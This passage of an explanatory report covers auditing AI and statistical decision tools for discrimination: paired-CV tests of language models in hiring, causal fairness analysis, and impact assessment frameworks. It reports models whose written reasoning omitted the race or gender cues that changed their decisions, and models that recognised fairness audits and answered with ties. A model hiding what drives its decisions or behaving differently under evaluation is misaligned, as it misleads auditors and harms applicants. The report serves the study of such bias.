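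Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning on 63 CVs where its decision changed with the applicant's group, and found no mention of race or gender. An auditor who read this reasoning without running paired tests would have found no sign of this bias.

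A model can also favour different groups on different questions. Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. An employer could end up using a model that selects more women for interview but suggests lower salaries for them.

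The versions in this study differed in adjectives and similar phrases as well as in names, titles and pronouns. The male applicant might be "decisive" and the female one "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When the researchers separated the two kinds of signal, the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four of eight tests. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The adjectives and similar phrases produced the rest. The amount of "gender bias" an audit reports can therefore depend heavily on what the auditor chose to vary.

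The most recent models show little bias when only the name changes. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used 40,726 requests to have five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score, approve or rank cases in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.05 points higher than those with white names on a five-point scale, and the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval within ±0.5 points.

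Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the rankings to check that their test could detect bias. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. The study is therefore good evidence against large gaps when prompts are short and simple, but its prompts did not include the kind of company details that changed Karvonen and Marks' results.

Developers also test for bias, but not always this kind. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6, called a system card, has a chapter on bias that is less than a page long and lists one evaluation, "first-person fairness". It tests whether a chatbot treats its users differently, for instance according to their names. This matters to users but provides little evidence of how the model would screen job applicants.

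Dialect still produces large and consistent gaps. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional than texts in standard English, and their writers as less educated and less hireable. The gap in hireability was significant for 14 of the models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias is stronger when models compare texts side by side. A dialect test is harder to interpret than a name test because it changes the writing itself, which an employer might say it is entitled to judge. But a model that passes a name test may still rate people lower for how they write.

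### Searching for cases automatically

Engineers have automated paired tests for models that work on tables of data, such as credit scorers. The tests search for records on which the prediction changes when only a protected trait changes. For example, a model might predict that a 23-year-old earns less than $50,000 a year but that an otherwise identical 33-year-old earns more.

There are too many possible records to test them all. One dataset in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) has 19 columns and about 4 quadrillion possible records. Search programs therefore start from real records, make pairs that differ only in the protected trait, and change the other columns of both records to look for pairs that the model treats differently. Some programs guide the search using only the model's outputs, while others use its internal numbers.

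Du and Chen's addition, CausalFT, first uses the training data to estimate which columns the protected trait influences directly, then picks the one with the strongest estimated effect. If the trait is age, this might be marital status or weekly working hours. During the search, the two records in a pair may differ in that column as well as in the protected trait, and the program changes only the other columns. This concentrates the search on combinations where the trait is likely to matter. At the end, CausalFT matches records again so that every pair it reports differs only in the protected trait.

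The researchers combined CausalFT with six existing search programs and tested it on eight datasets and four types of model. CausalFT improved the search in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons. Retraining the models on the cases it found nearly always made them more resistant to bias.

The program looks for failures wherever it can find them, so the number of cases it finds doesn't measure how many people a model harms. Some cases may also describe impossible people. Changing "male" to "female" in a census record can produce a woman whose relationship to the household is "husband". CausalFT helps by requiring one record in each pair to come from the real data, but the altered record can still be unrealistic.

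### Where paired tests can mislead

A name may signal social class as well as race. Among girls born in Massachusetts with the white-sounding names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used, about 92% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% for the Black-sounding names. If employers were reacting to class, the names of girls with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each racial group, but the correlation was slightly negative. Kline and colleagues also found no significant differences between first names of the same race and sex. These results suggest that employers were not reacting to class, but a language model may have learned other associations, so auditors need to repeat the check on the model.

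Names can also suggest age. Kline and colleagues chose names that were common among people born between 1974 and 1979, who are now around 50. Drawing both groups' names from the same birth years reduces the problem. Titles can have similar side effects. "Mrs" reveals that a woman is married, which Keita and colleagues found affected GPT-3.5's salary estimates. Researchers also dispute whether changing a name measures the effect of race at all. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) treats a changed decision as evidence of what influences the model, not of what causes disadvantage in the world.

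Invented cases may also be too strong or too weak to reveal bias. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 83% of the ads produced no callbacks for anyone, so responses to those ads could not show whether the employer preferred one group. An auditor can use borderline applications, where a small bias is most likely to change the decision, but the resulting gap will be larger than the one ordinary applicants face. Real applications to that employer are a better guide to how often the bias changes a decision.

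Language models may detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that differed only in the name, the models always declared a tie, and 89% of the time they later described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They also declared ties when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may just reflect the otherwise identical text. Whatever the cause, ties reveal no preference, so the researchers had to hide the comparison by including applications of varying quality to get a usable ranking.

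Rewording the instructions seems to matter less than changing the format. Gaebler and colleagues tried four rewordings on GPT-3.5 and found only modest changes, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect from two. But the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any group difference they measured in the rankings. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes four conflicting audits of overlapping sets of decision models. One found that swapping pronouns changed between 1% and 18% of verdicts. Another found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, partly because the model could answer "don't know". A third found that removing this option turned the abstentions into confident, stereotyped choices. An auditor should therefore use the same prompt, answer options and candidate order as the employer will.

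A tool can also pass a name test perfectly and still disadvantage a group. For instance, a rule against two-year career gaps rejects both Emily and Greg when the auditor gives them the same gap, but it rejects more women overall. Similarly, when Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and a simple model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text.

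Auditors can vary other signals besides names. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous CVs and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing. Models favoured the candidates from Black colleges. The preference shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige. An auditor could vary career gaps in the same way, but would first have to decide whether a gap is a sign of someone's sex or a fair thing for the employer to consider, because the test cannot settle that question.

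## The case for tracing a disparity to its causes

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. Officials feared a lawsuit and asked Peter Bickel, a Berkeley statistician, to examine the figures. There was never a lawsuit, according to The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), although many textbooks describe one.

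Each department chose its own students, so Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) compared men and women within departments. Few departments had a significant gap, and about as many appeared to favour women as men. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a University of Pennsylvania statistics exercise, gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
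|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Just over half of these men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. The University of Pennsylvania exercise then keeps each department's admission rates but assumes that men and women apply to the six departments in the same proportions. Under those conditions, 39% of men and 43% of women would be admitted.

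Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields. If so, retraining the committees would have achieved little. But other explanations fit the figures. Women may have avoided applying to some departments because those departments had a reputation for treating women badly. The records also contained no measure of applicants' qualifications, so equal admission rates within a department could hide discrimination if the women who applied were better qualified than the men.

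The argument for causal analysis is that the right remedy for a gap depends on its cause. If admissions staff mark women down, the university should stop them. If a department requires advanced mathematics and fewer women have studied it, the university has to check whether students need it, and could offer a preparatory course if they do. A gap can also come from a confounder. If applicants from one ethnic group are younger on average, and staff prefer older applicants, changing how staff respond to ethnicity will not close the resulting gap.

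A model trained only to select groups at equal rates can still discriminate. It might keep a penalty for being a woman and offset it with a bonus for a trait more common among women, so that women without the trait still lose out. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, prove that equalising selection rates in training is almost never enough to control the separate causal effects. They also argue that the law already depends on causes. The test for disparate treatment is whether a similar person from another group would have fared better, and plaintiffs in US disparate impact cases often have to show that a particular practice caused the disparity.

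### Causal graphs and structural models

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may influence the second, though the influence could turn out to be zero. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption, because it rules that influence out. A simple graph for Berkeley has arrows from gender to department, from department to admission, and from gender directly to admission. Department is a mediator because gender may affect admission through it.

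A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of the variables with arrows pointing to it and background factors from outside the model, such as how well an interview went. Plečko and Bareinboim use a simplified Berkeley with two departments. Let G be gender (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), W the department (1 for science, 0 for arts) and D the decision (1 for admission):

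P(G = 1) = 0.5

P(W = 1) = 0.5 + 0.2G

P(D = 1) = 0.1 + 0 × G + 0.7W

In this model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science. The university admits 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 59% of the men and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 45% of the women. These admission rates are invented, but the 14-point gap between them matches the gap in the six largest departments. The zero in the last equation means the university ignores gender.

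Suppose instead that men and women choose science equally often, and that the university gives men a 14-point advantage, so P(D = 1) = 0.1 + 0.14G + 0.7W. The admission rates are again 59% and 45%. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) also uses Berkeley to show that the same figures can come from a university that discriminates directly or from one where gender affects only the choice of department. An auditor could use records of who applied where to distinguish these two models, as long as no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of department and the decision.

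An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Setting G to 1 for everyone gives the share of all applicants who would get in if they chose departments, and the university responded to them, as though they were men. This can differ from the share of actual men who get in, because men and women may also differ in ways that gender did not cause. Some researchers object to treating race or sex as something one could intervene on, even in a thought experiment.

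### Computing a counterfactual for one person

An intervention describes a population, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether the tool would have selected them in particular if they had belonged to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, answer this in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the person's background factors from what the records show about them.
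2. Change the trait.
3. Recompute everything that the trait influences, keeping the background factors the same.

Suppose group A went to better schools than group B, and scores on a job test are 60 + U in group A and 50 + U in group B, where U is the part of a person's score that doesn't depend on group. An applicant from B who scores 58 has a U of 8, so they would have scored 68 if they had belonged to A. If the tool selects applicants who score 65 or more, it rejects this applicant but would have selected them as a member of A.

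A paired test would reveal no problem here, because the name on the application would change but the score would stay at 58, and the tool would reject both versions.

Real records seldom determine U exactly, so the first step usually gives a range of likely values and the third gives a probability. Let X stand for everything else on record about the person. A decision is counterfactually fair if, for every x and every pair of groups a and b:

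P(D_{G←a}(U) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(D_{G←b}(U) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

The left side is the chance of selection for a person from group a with record x. The right side is the same person's chance had they belonged to group b. Both sides use the person's real record to infer U, but on the right side the record may then change, as the test score did. For a model that gives a score, the equality must hold for every possible score.

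Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the trait doesn't influence. In the example, the tool would have to judge people on U, which amounts to adding 10 points to the scores of everyone in B. US employers could not do this with a job test, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting test scores by race or sex.

Fairness can also require knowing a person's protected trait. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving but knows that aggressive drivers like red cars. People of a certain race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge people of that race. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that includes race when fitting its model can separate the two reasons for buying a red car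 and charge only for aggression.

### The law-school example

Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They set out to predict each student's first-year average grade from earlier grades, score on the law-school admission test (LSAT), race and sex. The researchers believed race and sex had influenced the earlier grades, the LSAT scores and the first-year grades, so none of the recorded variables was safe to use directly. They built two predictors that avoided this problem in different ways.

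The first assumes that each student has a hidden level of knowledge, K, that does not depend on race or sex. With R for race and S for sex, the model is:

earlier grades ~ Normal(b₁ + w₁K + w₂R + w₃S, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + w₄K + w₅R + w₆S))

first-year grades ~ Normal(w₇K + w₈R + w₉S, 1)

The researchers fitted these equations to the data, estimated K for each student and predicted first-year grades from K alone.

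The second predictor first predicts each student's earlier grades and LSAT score from race and sex, then subtracts these predictions from the actual values. If a student's grade average is 3.4 and the prediction for their race and sex is 3.1, the remainder is 0.3. The predictor then uses these remainders to predict first-year grades.

| Predictor | What it uses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
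| Unaware | Earlier grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Knowledge | The estimate of K | 0.929 |
| Remainders | What race and sex do not explain in earlier grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors were 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. Some of that loss of accuracy is intentional, since the researchers thought the first-year grades were biased too, and a predictor that matched them perfectly would reproduce the bias. But some critics argue that enforcing causal criteria can leave every group worse off.

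To check the two ordinary predictors, the researchers used the knowledge model to simulate students with their real traits and with changed ones. Changing race shifted the full predictor's results and, to a lesser extent, the unaware predictor's. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted model had found almost no effect of sex on earlier grades or LSAT scores.

This check assumed that the knowledge model was true, so it could not reveal a mistake in that model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not in general show which set is right. They recommend treating any such model as provisional.

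*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the law-school data to test a way of adjusting the predictions of an already trained model. In the comparison of Black and white students, the method had an error of 1.054, against 1.086 for a predictor based on K alone. It left unfairness of 0.009, compared with 0.088 for another method with almost the same error. The result depends on the estimate of K, and if that estimate carries traces of race, bias may persist even when the statistics show little disparity.

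### Accepting some paths and rejecting others

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of the trait, even through a requirement the organisation can defend. Under this criterion, the effect of department choice at Berkeley would count against the university. With path-specific criteria, someone decides which paths in the causal graph are acceptable, and the audit measures the trait's effect along the others.

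*Fair Enough?* (2023) uses Berkeley admissions to explain the difference between direct and indirect effects. An auditor who changes an applicant's gender but keeps the department fixed measures only the direct effect. Letting the department change to whatever the applicant would then have chosen adds the indirect effect.

Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) call an acceptable mediator a "resolving variable", and later work by Plečko and Bareinboim calls it a "business necessity", as Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) note in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, describe two of the methods for measuring effects along chosen causal paths. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) assumed linear relationships between the variables, while Chiappa (2019) measured effects along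 the paths that might be discriminatory. Chiappa's method, like that of Kusner and colleagues, infers hidden variables before it makes a prediction.

Suppose being a woman affects selection in three ways: directly, through work experience (W) and through career gaps (V). The employer can defend asking for experience but not penalising gaps. If neither mediator influences the other, and a stands for men and b for women, the effect along the path through career gaps is:

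P(D_{b, W_b, V_b} = 1) − P(D_{b, W_b, V_a} = 1)

In both terms, the tool treats people as women, and they have the experience they would have as women. The terms differ only in career gaps. The first uses the gaps these people would have as women, and the second uses the gaps they would have as men. The path-specific effect therefore combines how the tool responds to a gap with how much more often women have one. A paired test on career gaps measures only the tool's response.

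### Splitting a gap into three parts

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) showed how to divide the whole gap between two groups into a direct, an indirect and a spurious part. The spurious part comes from confounders, which influence the decision and vary with the trait without being caused by it. Plečko and Bareinboim give a version for the whole population. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up, it is:

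gap = P(D = 1 | G = b) − P(D = 1 | G = a)

direct part = P(D_{b, W_a} = 1) − P(D_a = 1)

indirect part = P(D_b = 1) − P(D_{b, W_a} = 1)

spurious part = [P(D = 1 | G = b) − P(D_b = 1)] − [P(D = 1 | G = a) − P(D_a = 1)]

D_a and D_b are the decisions if everyone belonged to group a or group b, respectively. D_{b, W_a} is the decision if the tool treated everyone as a member of group b, but each person had the mediators, such as experience, that they would have had in group a.

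The screening tool from earlier selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B. Suppose its records also show who has experience.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with experience | 80% | 60% |
| Selection rate with experience | 60% | 60% |
| Selection rate without experience | 10% | 5% |

If there are no confounders, the spurious part is zero and the auditor can calculate the rest from this table:

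A's experience and A's treatment: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50

A's experience and B's treatment: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49

B's experience and B's treatment: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38

If group A's members were treated as B's are but kept their own experience, their selection rate would fall by 1 point. If B's members had A's experience, their rate would rise by 11 points. These two effects add up to the 12-point gap between the groups.

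The employer therefore has two problems. Most of the gap comes from experience, so the employer needs to show that the job requires it. If the job does, the employer could train people or recruit more widely. If not, it should stop asking for experience. The direct part of the gap is small, but the employer can't defend it by showing that the job requires experience, because the tool treats people with the same experience differently. Of 1,000 applicants from B, 400 have no experience, and the tool selects 20 of them. It would select 40 at the rate for applicants from A with no experience.

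The split between direct and indirect parts depends on which change the calculation makes first. Giving B's members A's treatment first raises their rate from 38% to 40%, and then giving them A's experience raises it to 50%, so 2 points of the gap are direct and 10 are indirect. The direct part doubles because unequal treatment affects only people without experience, and B has twice as many. Neither order is wrong, so an auditor should report both splits, or at least say which order the figures use.

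An average direct effect can also hide discrimination that runs in opposite directions. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 percentage points less likely to hire older men than older women. If half the applicants are young, the average direct effect of gender is zero. Calculating the effect separately for each age group would reveal the discrimination against both young women and older men.

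Suppose a different tool selects 60% of applicants over 40 and 40% of younger ones, regardless of group. Half of group A is over 40 but only a quarter of group B, because B's families immigrated more recently. The tool therefore selects 50% of A and 45% of B. If the groups are the same size, the selection rate would be 47.5% whether everyone were treated as a member of A or of B, so the direct and indirect parts are zero and the whole 5-point gap is spurious. The technical term "spurious" doesn't mean harmless. Group B still gets fewer jobs, and the employer may have no good reason to prefer older people.

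### Carrying out a causal audit

An auditor starts by drawing the graph. Working out the arrows between every pair of variables can be difficult, so Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the standard fairness model, in which the auditor only has to sort variables into four groups: the protected trait, the outcome, the mediators that the trait may influence, and the confounders that it does not influence. The template assumes that no hidden variable influences more than one of these groups. The sorting requires people who know the field, because software cannot determine from the records alone whether, for example, a career gap is a consequence of someone's sex.

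The next step is to decide which paths are acceptable. An employer has an interest in calling every mediator a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim want lawyers, social scientists, policymakers and experts in the field to help interpret the measures. It would make sense to decide which paths are acceptable before anyone sees the estimates. The audit report should name the people who made these decisions and give their reasons, so that a regulator or an applicant can disagree with a particular choice.

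Then the auditor estimates the parts. Without confounders, the direct and indirect parts are:

direct part = Σ_w [P(D = 1 | b, w) − P(D = 1 | a, w)] × P(w | a)

indirect part = Σ_w P(D = 1 | b, w) × [P(w | b) − P(w | a)]

The first formula takes the gap between people with the same mediators and averages it over the mediators in group a. The second takes the difference in mediators and weights it by how the tool treats members of b. If confounders such as age are recorded, the auditor does both calculations separately for people with the same confounders and averages the results. Plečko and Bareinboim provide free software, faircause, for these analyses.

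Finally, the auditor reports the uncertainty, which can change the conclusion. If the screening tool assessed 1,000 people from each group, the 95% interval for the indirect part runs from about 9 to 13 points. For the direct part it runs from about 5 points against B to 3 points in B's favour, so the evidence for an overall direct effect is weak. But an auditor who reported only the overall direct effect would miss A's advantage among people without experience, for which the interval is about 0.3 to 9.7 points.

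These intervals account only for chance variation. If the graph is wrong, they may all be wrong too, so an auditor should repeat the analysis with any other graph that experts find plausible. If a confounder was not recorded, the auditor may be able to give only upper and lower bounds.

### A full application to court data

Rho and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica had published scores along with defendants' race, sex, age, previous offences and whether the current charge was a felony. Rho and colleagues reduced each variable to two values, coding race as African American or not and counting any score above 5 as high.

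The researchers used a program that checked which variables were still associated after taking others into account, and produced a set of causal graphs that fitted the data. They then ruled out arrows that they thought made no sense, such as one from the current charge to earlier offences. They also allowed for hidden common causes.

A second program generated complete models that fitted both the graph and the data. It discarded the first 2,000 and calculated the direct, indirect and spurious effects in each of the next 4,000. The interval for each effect covered the middle 95% of its 4,000 values.

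African Americans were 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high COMPAS score. The final graph contained no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects were zero and the entire gap was spurious, with an interval from 23 to 28 points. COMPAS was therefore fair with respect to race under the definition of Kusner and colleagues. Rho and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a spurious gap in an algorithm's scores should still count as unfair when nobody knows all the variables behind it, which might include a defendant's zip code.

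The estimates for age and sex were less precise. The interval for the direct effect of being over 30 ran from a 24-point reduction in the chance of a high score to almost no effect. The interval for the indirect effect of being male ran from a 6-point reduction to a 17-point increase.

The zeros for race are assumptions built into the graph, so they are weak evidence that race had no causal effect. Plečko and Bareinboim used the same court data but treated previous offences as a mediator that race may influence. When Rho and colleagues introduced their method, they noted that a biased judge may treat the same conduct more harshly if the defendant is Black, which would give that defendant a longer record. If that happened here, part of the 25 points is an indirect effect of race. Reducing every variable to two values may also have made real links harder for the software to detect.

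### Traits that vary by degree

Age is harder to analyse than a trait with two values, because there is no single change to make. An auditor would need 1,378 comparisons to cover every pair of ages from 18 to 70. Edström and colleagues instead use slopes, which show how much a prediction changes with each extra year of age.

The first requirement is that an unacceptable path has zero effect for everyone. The effect of the path from age to previous offences to predicted risk, for example, is the change in offences per year of age multiplied by the change in predicted risk per offence.

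The second requirement is that the slope of the prediction along each step of an acceptable path has to match the slope in the real data. For example, an extra offence should raise the predicted risk by as much as it raises the actual risk. In a simulation, the true outcome fell by 1 for each unit of the protected trait and rose by 1 for each unit of two acceptable factors. When the researchers stopped a model from using the trait, its slopes for the acceptable factors fell to about 0.5, because both factors were correlated with the trait and the model used them as substitutes for it.

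Edström and colleagues prove that, for a direct effect of the trait, a predictor can meet both requirements only if the acceptable factor w has the same effect at every value x of the trait:

∂²E[Y | x, w, other causes] / ∂w∂x = 0

Suppose a previous offence is a stronger sign of future offending at 20 than at 50. A model that ignores age has to use one slope for both, and it will be wrong for at least one of them. When the condition fails, the developer has to compromise. Edström and colleagues add two penalties during training, one for any remaining unacceptable effect and one for distorting the acceptable slopes, and the developer chooses the weight of each.

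They tried this on the COMPAS data, this time predicting actual reoffending. They treated the direct effects of race, sex and age as unacceptable and effects through previous offences and the current charge as acceptable. Across 1,000 resampled versions of the data, the model with heavy weights on both penalties preserved the acceptable slopes much better than the other constrained models, but it left slightly more of the unacceptable effects. It predicted about as accurately as most of the others.

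## The case for assessing the effects on people and communities

A causal analysis can show an employer why its screening tool rejects more people from group B, but not what happens to those people afterwards. Selection rates, error rates and paired tests have the same limit because they measure only decisions. The harm from a decision depends on how it changes someone's life, who bears the consequences and whether anyone can undo them.

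In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a model that selected childcare benefit claims for fraud checks. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), when the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. A table of error rates would not show these harms, because it counts each wrongly selected parent as one false positive, the same as a person who receives an irrelevant advertisement.

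Affected people may also object to things that don't appear in a table of decisions. Kersing (2026) quotes Ceylan, a Dutch welfare recipient, on the benefits system: "You come out more damaged than how you entered." Ceylan's first demand is that the municipality show people everything it holds on them, including notes and notifications.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes impacts, which assessors measure, from harms, which people experience. For example, an environmental assessor measures the pollutants in a river, but the harm is illness or inedible crops. Connecting the two can take a chemist who knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body and a psychologist who knows how exposed children learn. A false positive rate is likewise a proxy for harm, and someone has to find out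 how well it reflects the harm people experience.

### How an assessment proceeds

A thorough impact assessment has six steps:

1. The organisation describes how it will use the system: which decision it informs, how often, and what staff will do with its output.
2. It lists the people and groups whom the system could affect, including people who never deal with it directly, such as an applicant's children.
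3. It consults them, ideally while it can still change the design.
4. It rates each harm by how serious it is, how many people it reaches, how likely it is and how far anyone can reverse it.
5. It chooses remedies, or decides not to go ahead.
6. After launch it checks whether the forecast was right, and it repeats the assessment when the system or its use changes.

Rating the harms takes the most judgement. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a guide from the Council of Europe, Europe's main human rights organisation, suggests rating them separately for each affected group, because the same harm may be more serious for some groups, affect a larger share of their members or be harder for them to overcome. The guide leaves users to decide how to combine the ratings, but suggests considering both grave harms to a few people and mild harms to many.

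Every rating also needs a baseline, so assessors compare a project with what would happen without it or under an alternative. Metcalf and colleagues therefore call assessment partly a thought experiment. For a screening tool, the alternative is usually a recruiter who reads the applications and may be biased.

### A wrongful rejection, assessed

The screening tool from the earlier example wrongly rejects 20% of the suitable applicants in each group, which is 100 people from A and 60 from B. The harm to the two groups can still differ, even though the rates are the same.

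Suppose the employer uses the tool to fill warehouse jobs in a rural area, and rejected applicants have to wait a year before applying again. The employer lists applicants and their families as affected, and talks to past applicants. It learns that half of group B's applicants can't reach any other employer because they have no car, compared with a tenth of group A's. If these proportions hold among the suitable applicants the tool rejects, 30 people from B and 10 from A lose their only chance of local work for a year.

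| Rating | Wrongful rejection of someone with no other employer within reach |
|---|---|
| Seriousness | High: up to a year without local work |
| Reach | 40 of every 2,000 applicants, and their families |
| Likelihood | 10% for suitable applicants from B, 2% for those from A |
| Reversibility | Good until the employer fills the job, poor afterwards |

Given the last rating, one remedy is for a recruiter to reread the rejected applications before the employer fills the jobs. If this catches half the mistakes in each group, the number of people seriously harmed falls from 40 to 20, but suitable applicants from B still face five times the risk. Ending the one-year wait would help anyone the recruiter misses. After launch, the employer could count how many rejections the recruiter overturns and ask a sample of rejected applicants whether they have found work. Applicants with cars may be worse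 off than the employer assumes if other employers use the same tool.

Affected people may not value a remedy as much as its designers expect. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change people's basic opposition to it.

### Three instruments

Canada's federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since April 2019. According to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police are among those that have done so.

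The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 questions about mitigating that risk are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level, from Level I (up to 25%) to Level IV (above 75%). Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as those for peer review and human involvement.

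Suppose a benefits model has a risk score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. If it has 62 mitigation points, the department deducts 13.5 from the risk score. The new score of 76.5 is 45% of the maximum, which puts the model in Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would get no deduction and stay in Level III.

The scoring has some weaknesses. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department can score nothing for it and still get the full deduction. The questions about data carry slightly more risk points (55) than those about effects on people and the environment (52). Departments also have to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which one is right, so not knowing about a risk can make a system look safer.

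HUDERIA is voluntary and has no fixed score. It puts more emphasis on whether to build the system at all. Its "zero questions" include whether existing processes would solve the problem better, whether the effects would be equitable across groups and whether good enough data exist. It also covers effects on democracy and the rule of law. As part of the consultation method, assessors reflect on their own backgrounds and on whose views are missing, but the April 2026 edition lists the detailed materials for this step as still to be developed.

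The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, a duty that applies from 2 December 2027 under the delay Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment has to cover:

- how the organisation will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
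- which specific harms they risk;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the organisation to reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

| | Canada's assessment | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to do it | Federal departments | Nobody | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
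| Form | Scored questionnaire | Guidance that users can adapt | Written assessment with six required parts |
| Consulting affected people | Earns some mitigation points | Recommended in proportion to the risk | Not mentioned |
| Who receives the results | The public | The public, where appropriate | The market surveillance authority |

None of the three obliges an ordinary private employer to assess its screening tool, even though the AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk.

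### Groups that a model creates

An assessor listing affected groups will probably start with the traits that discrimination law protects, but a model can also sort people in ways the law doesn't cover. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes two kinds of unprotected group. Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners, gamblers, video gamers or poor people. Others mean nothing to people, because the model builds them from pixels, mouse movements or web traffic. A job applicant's choice of web browser can lower their chances, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life changing decisions*.

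The law may help if such a group closely matches a protected one, but Wachter thinks this is rare in practice. Courts are also unlikely to protect the new groups in their own right. Safari users, for example, can change browser, have no history of oppression and don't think of themselves as a community.

Wachter argues that these groups deserve protection anyway, because their members can lose the same things as anyone else who suffers discrimination, such as a job or a loan. An applicant could switch browsers but won't, because they don't know that the browser matters, so the trait is as hard to escape as one they were born with. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability" and names five sources of it: opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntariness and invisibility, and the lack of a social concept for the group.

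Every predictive model sorts people into groups, so a law that protected all of them would leave little room for prediction. An impact assessment avoids some of this difficulty because it can start from the harm. An assessor can find the people who suffer the worst errors and then look for what they have in common, whether or not the law protects that trait. Consulting these people is harder. An employer can invite single parents to a meeting, but it can't invite people who move a mouse in a certain way, because those people don't know they belong to a group.

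### Amsterdam's Smart Check

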